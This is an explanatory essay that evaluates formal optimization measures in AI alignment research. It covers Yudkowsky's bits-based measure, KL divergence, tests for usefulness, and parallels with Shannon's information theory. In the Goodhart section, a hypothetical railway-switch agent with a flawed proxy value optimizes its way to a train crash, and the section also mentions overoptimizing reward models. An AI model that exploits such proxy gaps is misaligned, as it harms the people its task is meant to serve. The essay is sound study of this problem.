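# Judging Whether Formal Measures of Optimization Have Been Useful in Alignment Research

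## What optimization measures are and what they were meant to do

An optimization measure is a formula that assigns a number to how much optimization has occurred, or to how strongly a system optimizes. Optimization here means steering the world toward some outcomes rather than others. A chess program steers the board toward wins, and a design team steers metal toward a working car. The formulas come mostly from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Much of the worry in that field is about systems that steer very effectively toward the wrong outcome, which is a reason to measure how effectively a system steers. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the best-known measure in two blog posts in 2008. Other researchers have since proposed alternatives, and they disagree about whether such measures have been useful.

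Researchers have also not settled what they are measuring. Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, acknowledges in *Defining optimization* that no formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted, and that people tend to feel they know one when they see it.

### Outcomes, preferences and utilities

Most of the formulas start from a set of possible outcomes and some account of which are better. The weakest such account is a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better without measuring how much better one is than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry builds this ordering from an agent's preferences between every pair of options.

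A ranking of outcomes isn't always enough to choose between gambles. An example from the discussion under MacDermott's *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) has five states, ranked A, B, C, D, E from worst to best. One gamble gives B with probability 30% and D with probability 70%; the other gives A with 40% and E with 60%. The ranking alone doesn't determine which gamble is better, but a utility function can, because it assigns a number to each outcome. If the states have the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both gambles have an expected utility (the sum of each value times its probability) of 2.4. Raising E from 4 to 5 leaves the ranking unchanged but increases the second gamble's expected utility to 3.0, making it the better choice.

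Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, worked out how to represent the strength of preferences on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an interval scale. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales too. They have different zeros and degree sizes but describe the same temperatures. Similarly, a utility function still represents the same preferences if someone adds a constant to every value or multiplies them all by a positive number. Only ratios of differences between utilities are meaningful, so a measure that doubles when the utilities double depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

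### Yudkowsky's measure, step by step

The first of the two posts, Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008), begins with the example of a Toyota Corolla. The car contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange that many atoms would make a vehicle at all, let alone one as good as a Corolla. The designers therefore hit a very small target in a huge space of possible arrangements, and Yudkowsky proposed to measure optimization by how small the target is. The calculation has three steps.

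Rank the outcomes by the optimizer's own preferences. Then take the outcome that actually came about and add up the probability, in the absence of optimization, of everything ranked at least as high. Finally take the logarithm of that probability to base 2 and drop the minus sign:

optimization power of outcome x = −log₂ (baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as x)

The measure is in bits, and each extra bit halves the size of the target. Twenty bits corresponds to a target of about one in a million. The measure uses a logarithm because real feats of optimization are so improbable that the raw fractions become unwieldy. Yudkowsky remarks in the second and fuller post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), that it would take far more than a trillion random shufflings of a book's letters to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

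MacDermott gives a simple example with eight equally likely outcomes, in which the optimizer achieves the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the baseline probability of doing that well is 1/4, and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits and the worst 0.

Even when the outcome and the ranking stay the same, the score depends on the baseline distribution, which gives the probabilities the outcomes would have if the optimizer were absent or took some default action. If the two best outcomes each had a probability of 1/64, their combined probability would be 1/32, and the same second-best result would score 5 bits. If each had a probability of 1/4, so that things were likely to go well anyway, that result would score only 1 bit.

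The choice of baseline therefore matters a great deal. Counting outcomes as equally likely, the simplest option in the 2008 posts, quickly fails outside toy cases. One commenter under MacDermott's post imagines a list with one entry for "the laws of physics hold" and a vast number of entries for the ways they might break. By simple counting, anything that prefers the first entry is an extremely powerful optimizer just because the laws of physics continue to hold. The usual remedy is to use a counterfactual baseline, such as what would happen without the agent. In another example from that discussion, the owner of a tidying robot is nearly certain that the room would stay untidy without it, giving tidiness a probability of 1/2048. The robot tidies the room and scores 11 bits. If the owner had shared the flat with someone who cleans up half the time, the robot would have scored 1 bit for the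 same work. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) suggests measuring against a fixed reference agent, possibly one that always takes a "null action" and lets the environment run its course.

The baseline still depends on the optimizer's surroundings. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, as another commenter on MacDermott's post observes, and working out the right default probabilities may be most of the problem that the measure was supposed to solve. The reply there is that a controlled experiment is enough, with the messy room set up twice, once with the robot and once without. That works for a room, but it is harder to see how to run the experiment for a system that exists only once and acts on the whole world.

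The formula uses only the ranking of outcomes. The second best of three outcomes scores 0.58 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Yudkowsky knew this and offered an extension for cases where a utility function is also available. It ranks possible plans by expected utility and measures how small a share of them would do at least as well as the chosen plan. MacDermott handles uncertain results by averaging the scores of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so an action that leads to the best of the eight outcomes half the time and to the worst otherwise gets 1.5 bits.

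Yudkowsky called this quantity "optimization power", but Dovetail's *Optimization* uses the phrase only for optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics.

### KL divergence

A second quantity turns up in much of the later work. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a new distribution P and an old one Q, take each outcome, find the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's, and average these logarithms using P's probabilities as weights:

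KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. For example, if a process with two possible outcomes starts at probabilities (0.5, 0.5) and ends at (0.9, 0.1), the first outcome contributes 0.9 × log₂ 1.8, or about 0.76 bits, and the second contributes 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, or about −0.23 bits. The total is about 0.53 bits. The order of the two distributions matters, since the reverse change gives about 0.74 bits.

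KL divergence does not depend on which outcomes are preferred. Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.1, 0.9) gives 0.53 bits, the same as moving to (0.9, 0.1), even if the second outcome is a disaster. Optimization power would differ between the two moves because it is based on a ranking of the outcomes. The two measures agree in one special case, when an optimizer rules out every outcome below some threshold and leaves the rest in their original proportions. For example, if there are eight equally likely outcomes and only the best two remain possible, the KL divergence is log₂(8/2), or 2 bits, which is also the optimization power of the second-best outcome.

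### Proxies and Goodhart's law

People can rarely write down what they want, so they optimize a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as exam marks for learning. In current AI training, the proxy is often the score from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people will prefer. The problem with proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed of British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The best-known version is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, quoted in Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call the resulting failure overoptimization, which means using a metric so much that further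 optimization does nothing or does harm.

"To such an extent" implies a quantity, which an optimization measure could supply. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a model small enough to work by hand. An agent controls two railway switches, each of which sends a train straight on or makes it turn. People value the four possible states at 0.9 (both trains go straight), 0.7 and 0.4 (one train turns), and 0.0 (both turn and crash). The agent assigns the same values to the first three states but values the crash at 1.0.

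The model has a starting distribution over the states and a number k for "optimizing power". At k = 0 nothing changes, and as k grows the probability piles up on the states that the agent values most. One rule that behaves this way multiplies each state's starting probability by e raised to the power of k times the agent's value, then rescales so that the total is 1. Starting from four equally likely states, the rule gives these figures:

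| Optimizing power k | Chance of a crash | Expected value to the agent | Expected value to people | KL divergence from the start (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.94 |

Weak optimization of the faulty proxy does almost no damage, but strong optimization ends in a crash. The last column describes the same process without reference to anyone's values. Yudkowsky's measure gives the crash 2 bits on the agent's ranking and 0 bits on the human one, so a high score means a good outcome only according to the preferences used to compute it. The example was designed to go wrong, so it is not evidence of how often real proxies give high scores to states like the crash.

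### The jobs the 2008 measure was given

Yudkowsky had several uses in mind, and they are different enough that the measure could do well at one and badly at another.

One intended use of optimization measures was as evidence that an optimizer is present. The score measures how surprising a result would be without an optimizer, so a high score should make an observer more confident that there is one. Yudkowsky wrote that the quantity "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", the rule for revising beliefs by comparing how well rival hypotheses predicted what happened. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* objected with an example. Suppose any optimizer present would have achieved at least 100 bits, and the result shows 10. The chance of doing at least this well without an optimizer was only 1 in 1,024, but an optimizer would never have stopped at 10 bits, so the result is evidence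 against one. The commenter compared the mistake to a familiar misuse of p-values. The objection seems right, because an update needs the probability of the actual result under both hypotheses, and the score gives, at best, something close to one of them. The commenter allowed that the inference might be valid if an optimizer were equally likely to exert any number of bits, but there is no obvious reason to assume that.

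Optimization measures were also meant to help decide when to describe something as having goals, which philosophers call taking the intentional stance. If a coin is flipped thirty times, one could claim that a mind wanted exactly the resulting string and exerted 30 bits of optimization to get it. Yudkowsky's answer is to compare message lengths. Specifying the string the mind wanted takes 30 bits, the same as recording the flips, so adding a goal doesn't shorten the description. Describing the chess computer Deep Blue as wanting to win does shorten it, because a spectator can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. There must also be no simpler description available, which rules out saying that a two-headed coin wants to land heads.

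The result of this test depends on who applies it. Yudkowsky accepted that a powerful enough mind could model human brains like the moving parts of a machine, without needing to mention human goals. The test also relies mostly on message length, and the bits of optimization power are one part of the message.

The third purpose was to serve as an ideal. Yudkowsky called optimization power a "gold standard" for people designing practical algorithms, a simple mathematical statement of what they are trying to do when they build something more complicated and efficient. Bayesian updating and expected utility maximization serve as ideals in other areas, and few people object that nobody carries them out exactly.

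Finally, the measure was meant to help define intelligence, which Yudkowsky called "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization power alone is not enough for this because, as a commenter under *Optimization* pointed out, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search if time and resources don't count. In that post, Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used, which makes evolution stupid by human standards even though it produced the butterfly. "Cross-domain" rules out Deep Blue, which could only play chess. The 2008 posts do not give a formula for "efficient" or "cross-domain" comparable to the one for optimization power, so the measure leaves much of this definition of intelligence unspecified.

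A claim about safety motivated all four. Yudkowsky argued that the notion of a powerful optimization process was both necessary and sufficient for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale, because whether such a machine is "really intelligent" makes no difference to the people it kills. His argument supports using the notion, and one can accept it without ever measuring optimization in bits.

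Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* states that exact values will be out of reach for the vast majority of real-world problems, and his *Optimization* confines exact measurement to small, formal domains. Following the three steps for the Corolla would require someone to rank every arrangement of its atoms and say how probable each was without the designers. So it would be unfair to fault the measure for failing to produce numbers for real-world problems, at least where it was meant to serve as an ideal. The criticism is fairer where the measure was meant to provide evidence, since an observer who cannot even estimate the score has nothing to update on.

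### The other families

The rival measures mostly change one of the ingredients. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) adds up an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) replaces the improbable outcome with robust convergence, a whole system's tendency to end up in a small set of target states despite disturbances along the way. John Wentworth's proposal turns utilities into coding lengths, so that raising expected utility amounts to shortening the expected description of the world. Scott Garrabrant's uses the smallest KL divergence from the baseline that would achieve an equally good result.

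Machine learning researchers commonly use the KL divergence between a trained model and its reference model, which is the same model before that round of optimization. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a general version, an objective that rewards a high score and subtracts the divergence from a reference distribution. Its solution has the same form as the rule in the railway example, which multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the score and rescales the results. The last family, measures of goal-directedness, assesses how far the pursuit of a goal explains a system's behaviour, or how far the system uses its abilities to pursue one.

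## Four tests for a measure, and what counts as passing

The usefulness of each optimization measure has to be judged separately, because the formulas differ and people want them for different purposes. KL divergence, for example, might be good for tracking how far training has moved a language model but no help in deciding whether a system has goals. So anyone judging a measure should write down three things before looking at any evidence.

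The judge should name the exact formula, with every ingredient filled in. "Optimization power" alone isn't enough, since the tidying robot scored 11 bits against one baseline and 1 bit against another. The judge should also name the formula's job, such as showing that an optimizer is present or limiting how far a model drifts in training. Finally, the judge should name the fallback, which is what people would use if the formula didn't exist. That may be expected utility, a reward model's score, a count of training steps or just the word "optimization". A formula deserves credit only for what it adds to the fallback, so a judge who doesn't name one will overrate nearly every formula.

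With those three things on paper, the judge can apply four tests.

| Test | Pass | Partial pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: confusion | People gave conflicting answers to a question that the judge can quote, the formula yields one answer, and people other than its author now accept it | The formula exposes an error or a hidden assumption, but the question stays open | The formula's answer depends on the very point in dispute, or the fallback had already settled it |
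| Two: proof | Someone has proved a theorem about something people cared about anyway, and the proof breaks if the fallback replaces the formula | The formula makes such a theorem simpler or its bound tighter, but another quantity would do | The only theorems are about the formula itself, or there are none |
| Three: computation | Two teams can compute the value on a system in real use and agree within a stated error | People can compute it only on toy systems, or can only estimate it with unknown error | Nobody has a procedure, or the procedure needs an input that nobody can supply |
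| Four: decision | The record of a safety decision cites the value, and a different value would have changed the decision | The value is among the recorded reasons, but nobody can show that it mattered | No record mentions the value, or the records contain only the word |

A safety decision is a recorded choice to train, release, restrict, delay, regulate or fund something for safety reasons. Funding more research on the formula doesn't count, because otherwise every measure with a grant would pass. To pass the proof test or the decision test, a formula must be load-bearing, which means that the proof or decision would fail or come out differently without it. The simplest check is to replace the formula with the fallback and see whether the proof fails or the decision changes.

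Two judges may still disagree about whether a theorem concerns something people cared about anyway. They can settle most such cases by looking for someone who stated the problem without the formula. If they find nobody, the lower of their two marks applies.

### The arguments behind the tests

The tests draw on a long dispute over whether this kind of theory helps with AI safety. Much of the dispute concerns Highly Reliable Agent Designs, a research programme championed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works. Researchers in the programme try to extend formal models of agents to cases where the agent is part of the world it reasons about. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, Rice and Manheim (2022) found that people had defended the programme with four different arguments, often without making clear which one they meant.

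The most modest argument is incidental utility, which claims only that people learn something of value for safety from the research, whether or not other research would teach them more. Wei Dai has defended decision theory as a way to understand how AI systems with flawed decision procedures could fail. Even a partial pass on one test would support this kind of claim, but it wouldn't show that the work was worthwhile overall. Dai also gave up decision theory partly because he feared it would speed up AI capabilities, and none of the four tests accounts for that sort of harm.

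People who argue from deconfusion make a much stronger claim, that nobody can align advanced AI while still confused about agency. They think becoming less confused comes first, even if no precise theory ever results. The argument from precise specification does require a theory precise enough for people to build an advanced AI system from the ground up. The argument from prediction requires a theory that lets people predict roughly what any agent will do, including an opaque machine learning model. Rice and Manheim put the difference in logical terms, saying that building requires a theory that works for at least one system, while prediction requires one that works for every system.

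This difference affects how a judge should mark the computation test. If an agent is designed with an explicit utility function and world model, its optimization power may be fairly easy to compute, which could be all its builder wants. That wouldn't help a company that has already trained a neural network and wants to know how strongly it optimizes. The judge should therefore check whether the measure can be computed for the system the job involves, rather than for an example that suits the formula's supporters.

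Rohin Shah expects MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise to support several further layers of theory or engineering. Daniel Dewey, at the funder Open Philanthropy, doubted that even a precise theory would be enough. He cited AIXI and Solomonoff induction, rigorous mathematical models of an ideal agent and an ideal predictor that people don't seem to have applied to real AI systems. Dewey's objection is the reason for keeping the test of computation separate from the test of proof, since a formula can support many theorems and still require too much computation to use.

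None of the four arguments depends on anyone having made a safety decision differently. The decision test adds this requirement, which is fair for any measure whose supporters say it will reduce risks from AI.

The standard for passing the confusion test comes mostly from Nate Soares (2018), whose account of MIRI's research plans defined deconfusion as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares gave the example of wondering, at age ten, how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were no clearer about this. By twenty, Soares was no longer confused, and didn't need Georg Cantor's talent to get there, because later mathematicians had worked out coherent concepts that a student could learn.

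A pass requires agreement from people other than the author. If a concept really removes a confusion, people who had no part in inventing it should be able to pick it up and stop contradicting one another, and a judge can look for that. A researcher's own sense of clarity is poor evidence, since confused people often feel clear, and Soares conceded that the case for MIRI's progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations.

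Soares also wrote that explaining the words "optimization" and "aiming" would take some care to avoid talking nonsense. His colleague Yudkowsky had published a formula for optimization ten years earlier, so at least one reader who was well placed to judge the formula did not think it had fully explained the word.

Wentworth (2022), in *Why Agent Foundations?*, set a harder standard: a measure should be the "True Name" of a concept, a mathematical formulation that keeps working as intended even under heavy optimization. In Wentworth's example, an engineer worried that a device is leaking its secrets by radio designs it so that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. Correlation picks up only linear relationships, so an adversary can still get the secrets using subtler statistics.

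For example, suppose an internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device leaks X². The correlation between the two is exactly zero, yet the leak shows whether X was 0. Mutual information, the average number of bits that one signal reveals about another, is 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits in X. If the engineer can reduce the mutual information to zero, an adversary who has only the leaked signal will learn nothing about X from it, whatever method they use.

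Wentworth's "acid test" for a True Name is to show, both by proof and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the formula also has the other properties people expect of the concept. The proof test and the computation test separate these two requirements because a measure can do well on one and badly on the other. Only some uses require a measure to withstand heavy optimization, so that isn't a separate test. If researchers calculate a measure for a finished model, nothing is being optimized against it. If a company trains a model to score well on the measure, or a regulator sets a limit on it, the training process or the company will tend to exploit gaps between the measure and the concept. For those uses, a judge should accept only computations made under that kind of optimization.

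People can also judge well without a formula. Wentworth's example is the one-time pad, a cipher that uses each random key only once, which seemed obviously secure long before anyone could prove it. But people also made disastrous mistakes with encryption, and without a theory they had trouble telling which parts of a scheme kept it safe. This is a reason to examine informal judgment as carefully as the formula.

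### Shannon's measure of information

Mutual information, from the theory Claude Shannon founded in 1948, is probably the best example of a formula in bits that justified the work put into it. Few measures in any field have done as well, so it would be harsh to require as much of an optimization measure. Mutual information is more useful as an example of a measure that passes than as the minimum standard for passing.

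Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), defined the entropy of a source of messages as

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the probabilities p of the possible symbols. For a source that produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits per letter. The obvious code spends two binary digits on each letter. Writing A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111 reduces the average to 1.75 digits, and Shannon proved that no code can do better. In general, if a channel carries C bits per second, an encoder can get as close as anyone likes to sending C/H symbols per second, and can never exceed it.

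Shannon's theorem about noisy channels was more surprising. He proved that every noisy channel has a capacity. At any rate below it, a suitable code can make errors as rare as anyone likes, and above it some errors are unavoidable. Engineers could always reduce errors by repeating a message, but it was natural to expect that making the errors vanish would slow transmission almost to nothing. Entropy clearly passes the test of proof here, because people wanted to know how fast they could send messages reliably before they had heard of entropy, and the answer depends on it.

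The same paper contains a good example of a formula clearing up a confusion, in this case about how much information a noisy channel carries. If a channel carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets 1% of them wrong, information arrives at 919 bits a second. Shannon got this figure by subtracting the receiver's remaining uncertainty, which is 81 bits a second. Subtracting only the errors would give 990, which is too high because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. When half the digits are wrong, the receiver could do equally well by flipping a coin, and Shannon's formula correctly gives zero, whereas subtracting the errors would give 500 bits a second.

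Shannon also calculated values for real messages. Three methods all suggested that about half of written English is redundant, counting patterns up to about eight letters long. One method was to delete letters from a text and have someone restore them. In 1951 Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text and estimated about one bit per character, with bounds of 0.6 and 1.3. Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, reports this experiment and also remarks that the probabilities of English text don't exist in any precise sense. An estimate with stated bounds is still enough to pass the computation test.

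Practical results took far longer, because Shannon had proved that good codes exist without showing how to construct them. He averaged the error rate over a huge collection of randomly chosen codes and found that the average was tiny, so at least one of the codes had to be that good. Using random codes in practice would have been hopeless, as Shannon more or less admitted, because a straightforward decoder has to compare the received signal with every possible message, and the number of messages doubles with each added bit.

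According to *Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006), the first error-correcting code went into space in 1968 on Pioneer 9, twenty years after Shannon's theorems. Voyager carried a much stronger combination of codes in 1977, and the compact disc standard of 1980 included error correction. In 1993, three researchers announced "turbo codes", which performed so close to Shannon's limit that many of their colleagues assumed they had made a mistake.

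Shannon's 1948 formula let engineers calculate for the first time how close a transmitter came to the theoretical minimum energy per bit. A transmitter that uses no code needs about 13 times that minimum to keep errors down to one in 100,000. The code that NASA adopted as a standard in the 1970s came within a factor of 1.8 of the minimum for its data rate, and turbo codes and their relatives later came within a factor of 1.3.

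Pierce, who had known Shannon at Bell Laboratories while the theory was taking shape, was more restrained after 25 years. He and others had hoped to get designs by "turning a mathematical crank", but this didn't work for most serious problems. They got "wisdom rather than knowledge", chiefly a general idea of what was possible and what wasn't, and clever people stopped inventing the equivalent of perpetual motion machines. That is a real benefit, and an optimization measure should also get credit for it if someone abandoned a hopeless safety plan because of a theorem that depends on the measure.

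### How a judge can go wrong

The easiest mistake is to count every citation as evidence that a measure is useful. A citation should count only if the citing work uses a value of the measure or a theorem about it. Pierce considered most of the papers published on information theory up to 1950 irrelevant to Shannon's work, and Shannon also complained that the theory had become fashionable. Noll, in *Claude E. Shannon*, quotes a 1956 warning that it "has perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". Anyone who had judged the theory by its popularity in 1950 would have correctly concluded that it was useful, but from mostly worthless evidence.

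A judge can also credit a formula with something that people achieved without it. Richard Hamming devised his error-correcting codes because relay computers and switching machines kept making errors, and according to Pierce, he made clear that information theory had not led him to them. A judge could still credit the theory with his codes, because error-correcting codes are its obvious success and Shannon's paper includes one of Hamming's. In alignment, the risk is crediting a formula for optimization with what people achieved using only the word "optimization". For instance, Yudkowsky's argument that a machine needn't be "really intelligent" to be dangerous doesn't depend on the formula.

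Theorems can also mislead because they can show that a formula is the only one that fits certain conditions without showing that it is useful. Shannon proved that entropy is the only formula, up to a choice of units, that satisfies three reasonable conditions, one of which is that splitting a choice into two stages shouldn't change the total. But he wrote that the theory didn't need this result, and that the real justification for the definitions lay in what followed from them. If someone proved a similar theorem about an optimization measure, a judge would still have to ask whether anything useful followed from the measure.

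Even a theorem with useful consequences covers only the system it describes. Suppose a theorem correctly shows that a device's radio signal has zero mutual information with a secret bit. The device may still be insecure, even if its power consumption also has zero mutual information with the secret. For example, the radio signal could be a random bit, and the power consumption could depend on whether that bit matches the secret one. An adversary who records both could then work out the secret.

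The last mistake is to remember only the formalisms that succeeded. Soares supported the case for deconfusion with Maxwell, who put Faraday's hundreds of pages on electromagnetism into three lines, and with calculus, whose methods Archimedes had partly anticipated. But we can't tell from a list of successes how often formalizing an idea is useful. Pierce describes some of the failures. Dennis Gabor proposed a unit of information called the logon in 1946, and Shannon later tried to define information more generally with a "lattice theory", which had too little structure to lead to anything very valuable. In 1928 Ralph Hartley had already measured information by a logarithm, based on the number of possible symbols, but his measure ignored noise and solved few of the hard problems. His formula was very close to the successful one and still did little, which should worry anyone who likes optimization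 power for its resemblance to information theory.

### How long to wait

Yudkowsky's measure is now eighteen years old. When information theory was that age, no spacecraft had yet used an error-correcting code. At a 1971 workshop in Florida, Ned Weldon argued that coding theorists were a small, inbred group that had lost touch with reality. People still remember the talk as "coding is dead". Costello and Forney think Weldon had a point about the algebraic methods that dominated the field. But other methods replaced them, electronics became about a million times faster, and error-correcting codes came to be used in practically every communication system.

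Information theory passed the proof test on the day it was published and the computation test within about three years. Only its practical results were late, because decoding took too much computation. Engineers knew this, and computation was getting cheaper. Its history therefore doesn't justify giving every formula half a century. Patience is reasonable when a measure has passed some tests early and its supporters can name an obstacle that is shrinking. It is much less reasonable when nobody knows which baseline to use, since faster computers won't solve that problem.

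Any deadline is somewhat arbitrary, but five years seems long enough for a measure to clear up a confusion or contribute to a proof, since these need only people and time to think. For the tests on computation and safety decisions, "too early" is a fair mark for about the first ten years. After that, it is fair only if an identifiable obstacle is shrinking.

Some tests are unfair to a measure however old it is. The computation test, for example, is unfair to optimization power when the measure serves only as an ideal for people who design algorithms, just as it would be silly to fail Shannon's noisy-channel theorem because its proof contains no practical code. The test still applies when someone uses the measure as evidence that an optimizer is present.

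In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) makes a broader case for exempting theory, noting that once people had the right definition of computation, they could make progress without checking it against reality. It is hard to know when a definition of optimization is right in that way, and past failures won't settle whether one is. *Bunk in AF* describes a defender of the field who sees bad theories as normal at this stage, and a sceptic who sees the same theories as evidence that there is no real field. Both would have better evidence if supporters of a measure predicted which test it would pass, and by when.

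## Checking that the measure says more than expected utility

Before applying the four tests, a judge should check that the formula adds something to the utility function it starts from. Several optimization measures take utilities as an input, and without these measures a researcher would naturally use expected utility. If the score only restates, in other units, how much an action raises expected utility, the research can't have needed the measure.

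The check takes only a small example and some arithmetic. The judge first multiplies all the utilities by 2 and adds 100, which doesn't change the preferences. If the score changes, it depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The judge then ranks several actions by score and compares that ranking with their ranking by expected utility. If the rankings differ, someone has to explain why an action with lower expected utility deserves a higher score. If they always agree, the measure is useful only if it does something else, such as letting people compare two systems' performance on different tasks.

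### Six formal conditions and an informal one

In *Optimisation Measures*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) wanted a mathematical theory of optimization modelled on Shannon's information theory, and they listed the conditions a measure in it should satisfy. In the table, p is the baseline distribution, and q and r are the distributions over outcomes that two actions produce. EU(q) is the expected utility under q, and OP(p, q, u) is the first action's score under the utility function u.

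| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | OP is continuous in p, q and u | Tiny changes in probabilities or utilities don't make the score jump |
| Invariance to scaling | OP(p, q, αu) = OP(p, q, u) for α > 0 | Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing |
| Invariance to shifting | OP(p, q, u + β) = OP(p, q, u) | Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing |
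| Zero for unchanged expected utility | OP(p, q, u) = 0 if EU(q) = EU(p) | An action that does no better or worse than the baseline scores zero |
| Strict monotonicity | OP(p, q, u) > OP(p, r, u) if EU(q) > EU(r) | More expected utility always means a higher score |
| Convex-linearity | OP(p, λq + (1−λ)r, u) = λOP(p, q, u) + (1−λ)OP(p, r, u) | A mixture of two actions scores the weighted average of their scores |

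A utility function has no natural unit or zero, so the measure needs the two invariance conditions. The next two conditions together make the score positive when an action does better than the baseline and negative when it does worse. Convex-linearity holds exactly when each outcome has its own score and an action's score is the average of those scores. Shannon's entropy is similarly an average of the information in individual messages.

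The informal condition is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought that being interesting was the most important condition and the hardest to formalize. They wanted a measure that leads to insights people would struggle to reach by thinking about utility directly.

### What the formal conditions leave

The six formal conditions turn out to leave very little room for an interesting measure. Proposition 1 in *Optimisation Measures* amounts to saying that a measure meets all six exactly when it has the form

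OP(p, q, u) = s × [EU(q) − EU(p)]

where s is a positive scale factor. It can depend on the baseline and the utilities, but not on what the action did. If the utilities double, s halves, so the score stays the same.

Convex-linearity makes an action's score an average of scores for single outcomes, so the outcome scores work like a utility function. Strict monotonicity ensures that this utility function ranks all gambles in the same order as u. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, two utility functions that rank gambles the same way differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant, so each outcome's score is s times its utility plus a constant. The baseline must score zero, so the constant is −s × EU(p).

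The conditions can't all hold if u may value every outcome equally. Shrinking the utilities toward zero never changes the score, by invariance to scaling. But once they reach zero, all actions have the same expected utility and must score zero, so any nonzero score would have to jump to zero, which breaks continuity. Excluding utility functions that value every outcome equally solves the problem and has no drawback.

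MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel give an example in which the scale factor s is 1 divided by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. This works only if the first outcome is better than the second, since otherwise improvements get negative scores. They dismiss this measure as just the expectation of a utility function. But they add that a scale factor that depends on the baseline and the utilities in a subtler way might still give something interesting, and they call the proposition only "moderately strong evidence" against that.

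Eleven years earlier, a commenter on Altair's *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) had suggested roughly this kind of scale factor, dividing by the standard deviation of the expected utilities of the agent's options. A similar measure divides by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, and it meets all six conditions as long as every outcome has some baseline probability. The score is then the number of standard deviations by which an action beats the baseline, much as education researchers report the effect of a teaching method. People could use it to compare results on tasks whose utilities have different units. For a single task with a fixed baseline, it ranks actions the same way expected utility does.

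Strict monotonicity alone guarantees the same ranking as expected utility. The other conditions make the gaps between scores proportional to the gaps in expected utility. So Proposition 1 implies that the measure can't show anything new about which of two actions did better at a given task, but it doesn't rule out a useful common scale for different tasks.

### Where the 2008 measure and expected utility disagree

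Yudkowsky's measure, the negative logarithm of the baseline probability of doing at least as well, fails three of the six conditions. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel show one failure with three outcomes that are equally likely under the baseline and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the middle outcome, while the other gives an even chance of the worst or the best.

The first action scores about 0.58 bits, like any second best of three equally likely outcomes. The best outcome scores log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and the worst scores 0, so the gamble averages 0.79 bits. The gamble gets the higher score although its expected utility is 2 and that of the sure thing is 3. The same calculation gives the other figures in this table:

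| What happens | Expected utility | Standard deviations above the baseline | 2008 score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baseline itself | 2.33 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Even chance of worst and best | 2 | −0.20 | 0.79 |
| Best outcome for certain | 4 | 0.98 | 1.58 |

The first row is perhaps the most awkward, because leaving the world alone scores 0.72 bits, more than an action that makes things better on average. This happens because averaging the bits treats them as utilities. In utility, the middle outcome is three quarters of the way from the worst to the best, but its score is only 37% of the best outcome's. The bits reflect how common each outcome was under the baseline, which need not match how much anyone values it.

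The measure also fails continuity. If the worst outcome's utility rises steadily from 0 to 3, the middle outcome's score stays at 0.58 bits until the two tie at 3, then drops to 0 because every outcome is now at least as good as the middle one.

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott had already tried to repair the measure by weighting each outcome's probability by how far its utility exceeds that of the worst outcome. This doesn't fix the example, where the middle outcome now scores 0 bits and the gamble about 0.40. The repaired measure also depends on outcomes that can't happen. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 raises the best outcome's score from 0.81 bits to 1.58. As the impossible outcome gets worse, the score rises toward the 2008 value, so the two posts are wrong that this flaw can make the score arbitrarily low. But "weird" still seems a fair description,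 since the score shouldn't change at all.

### Scores that depend on the units

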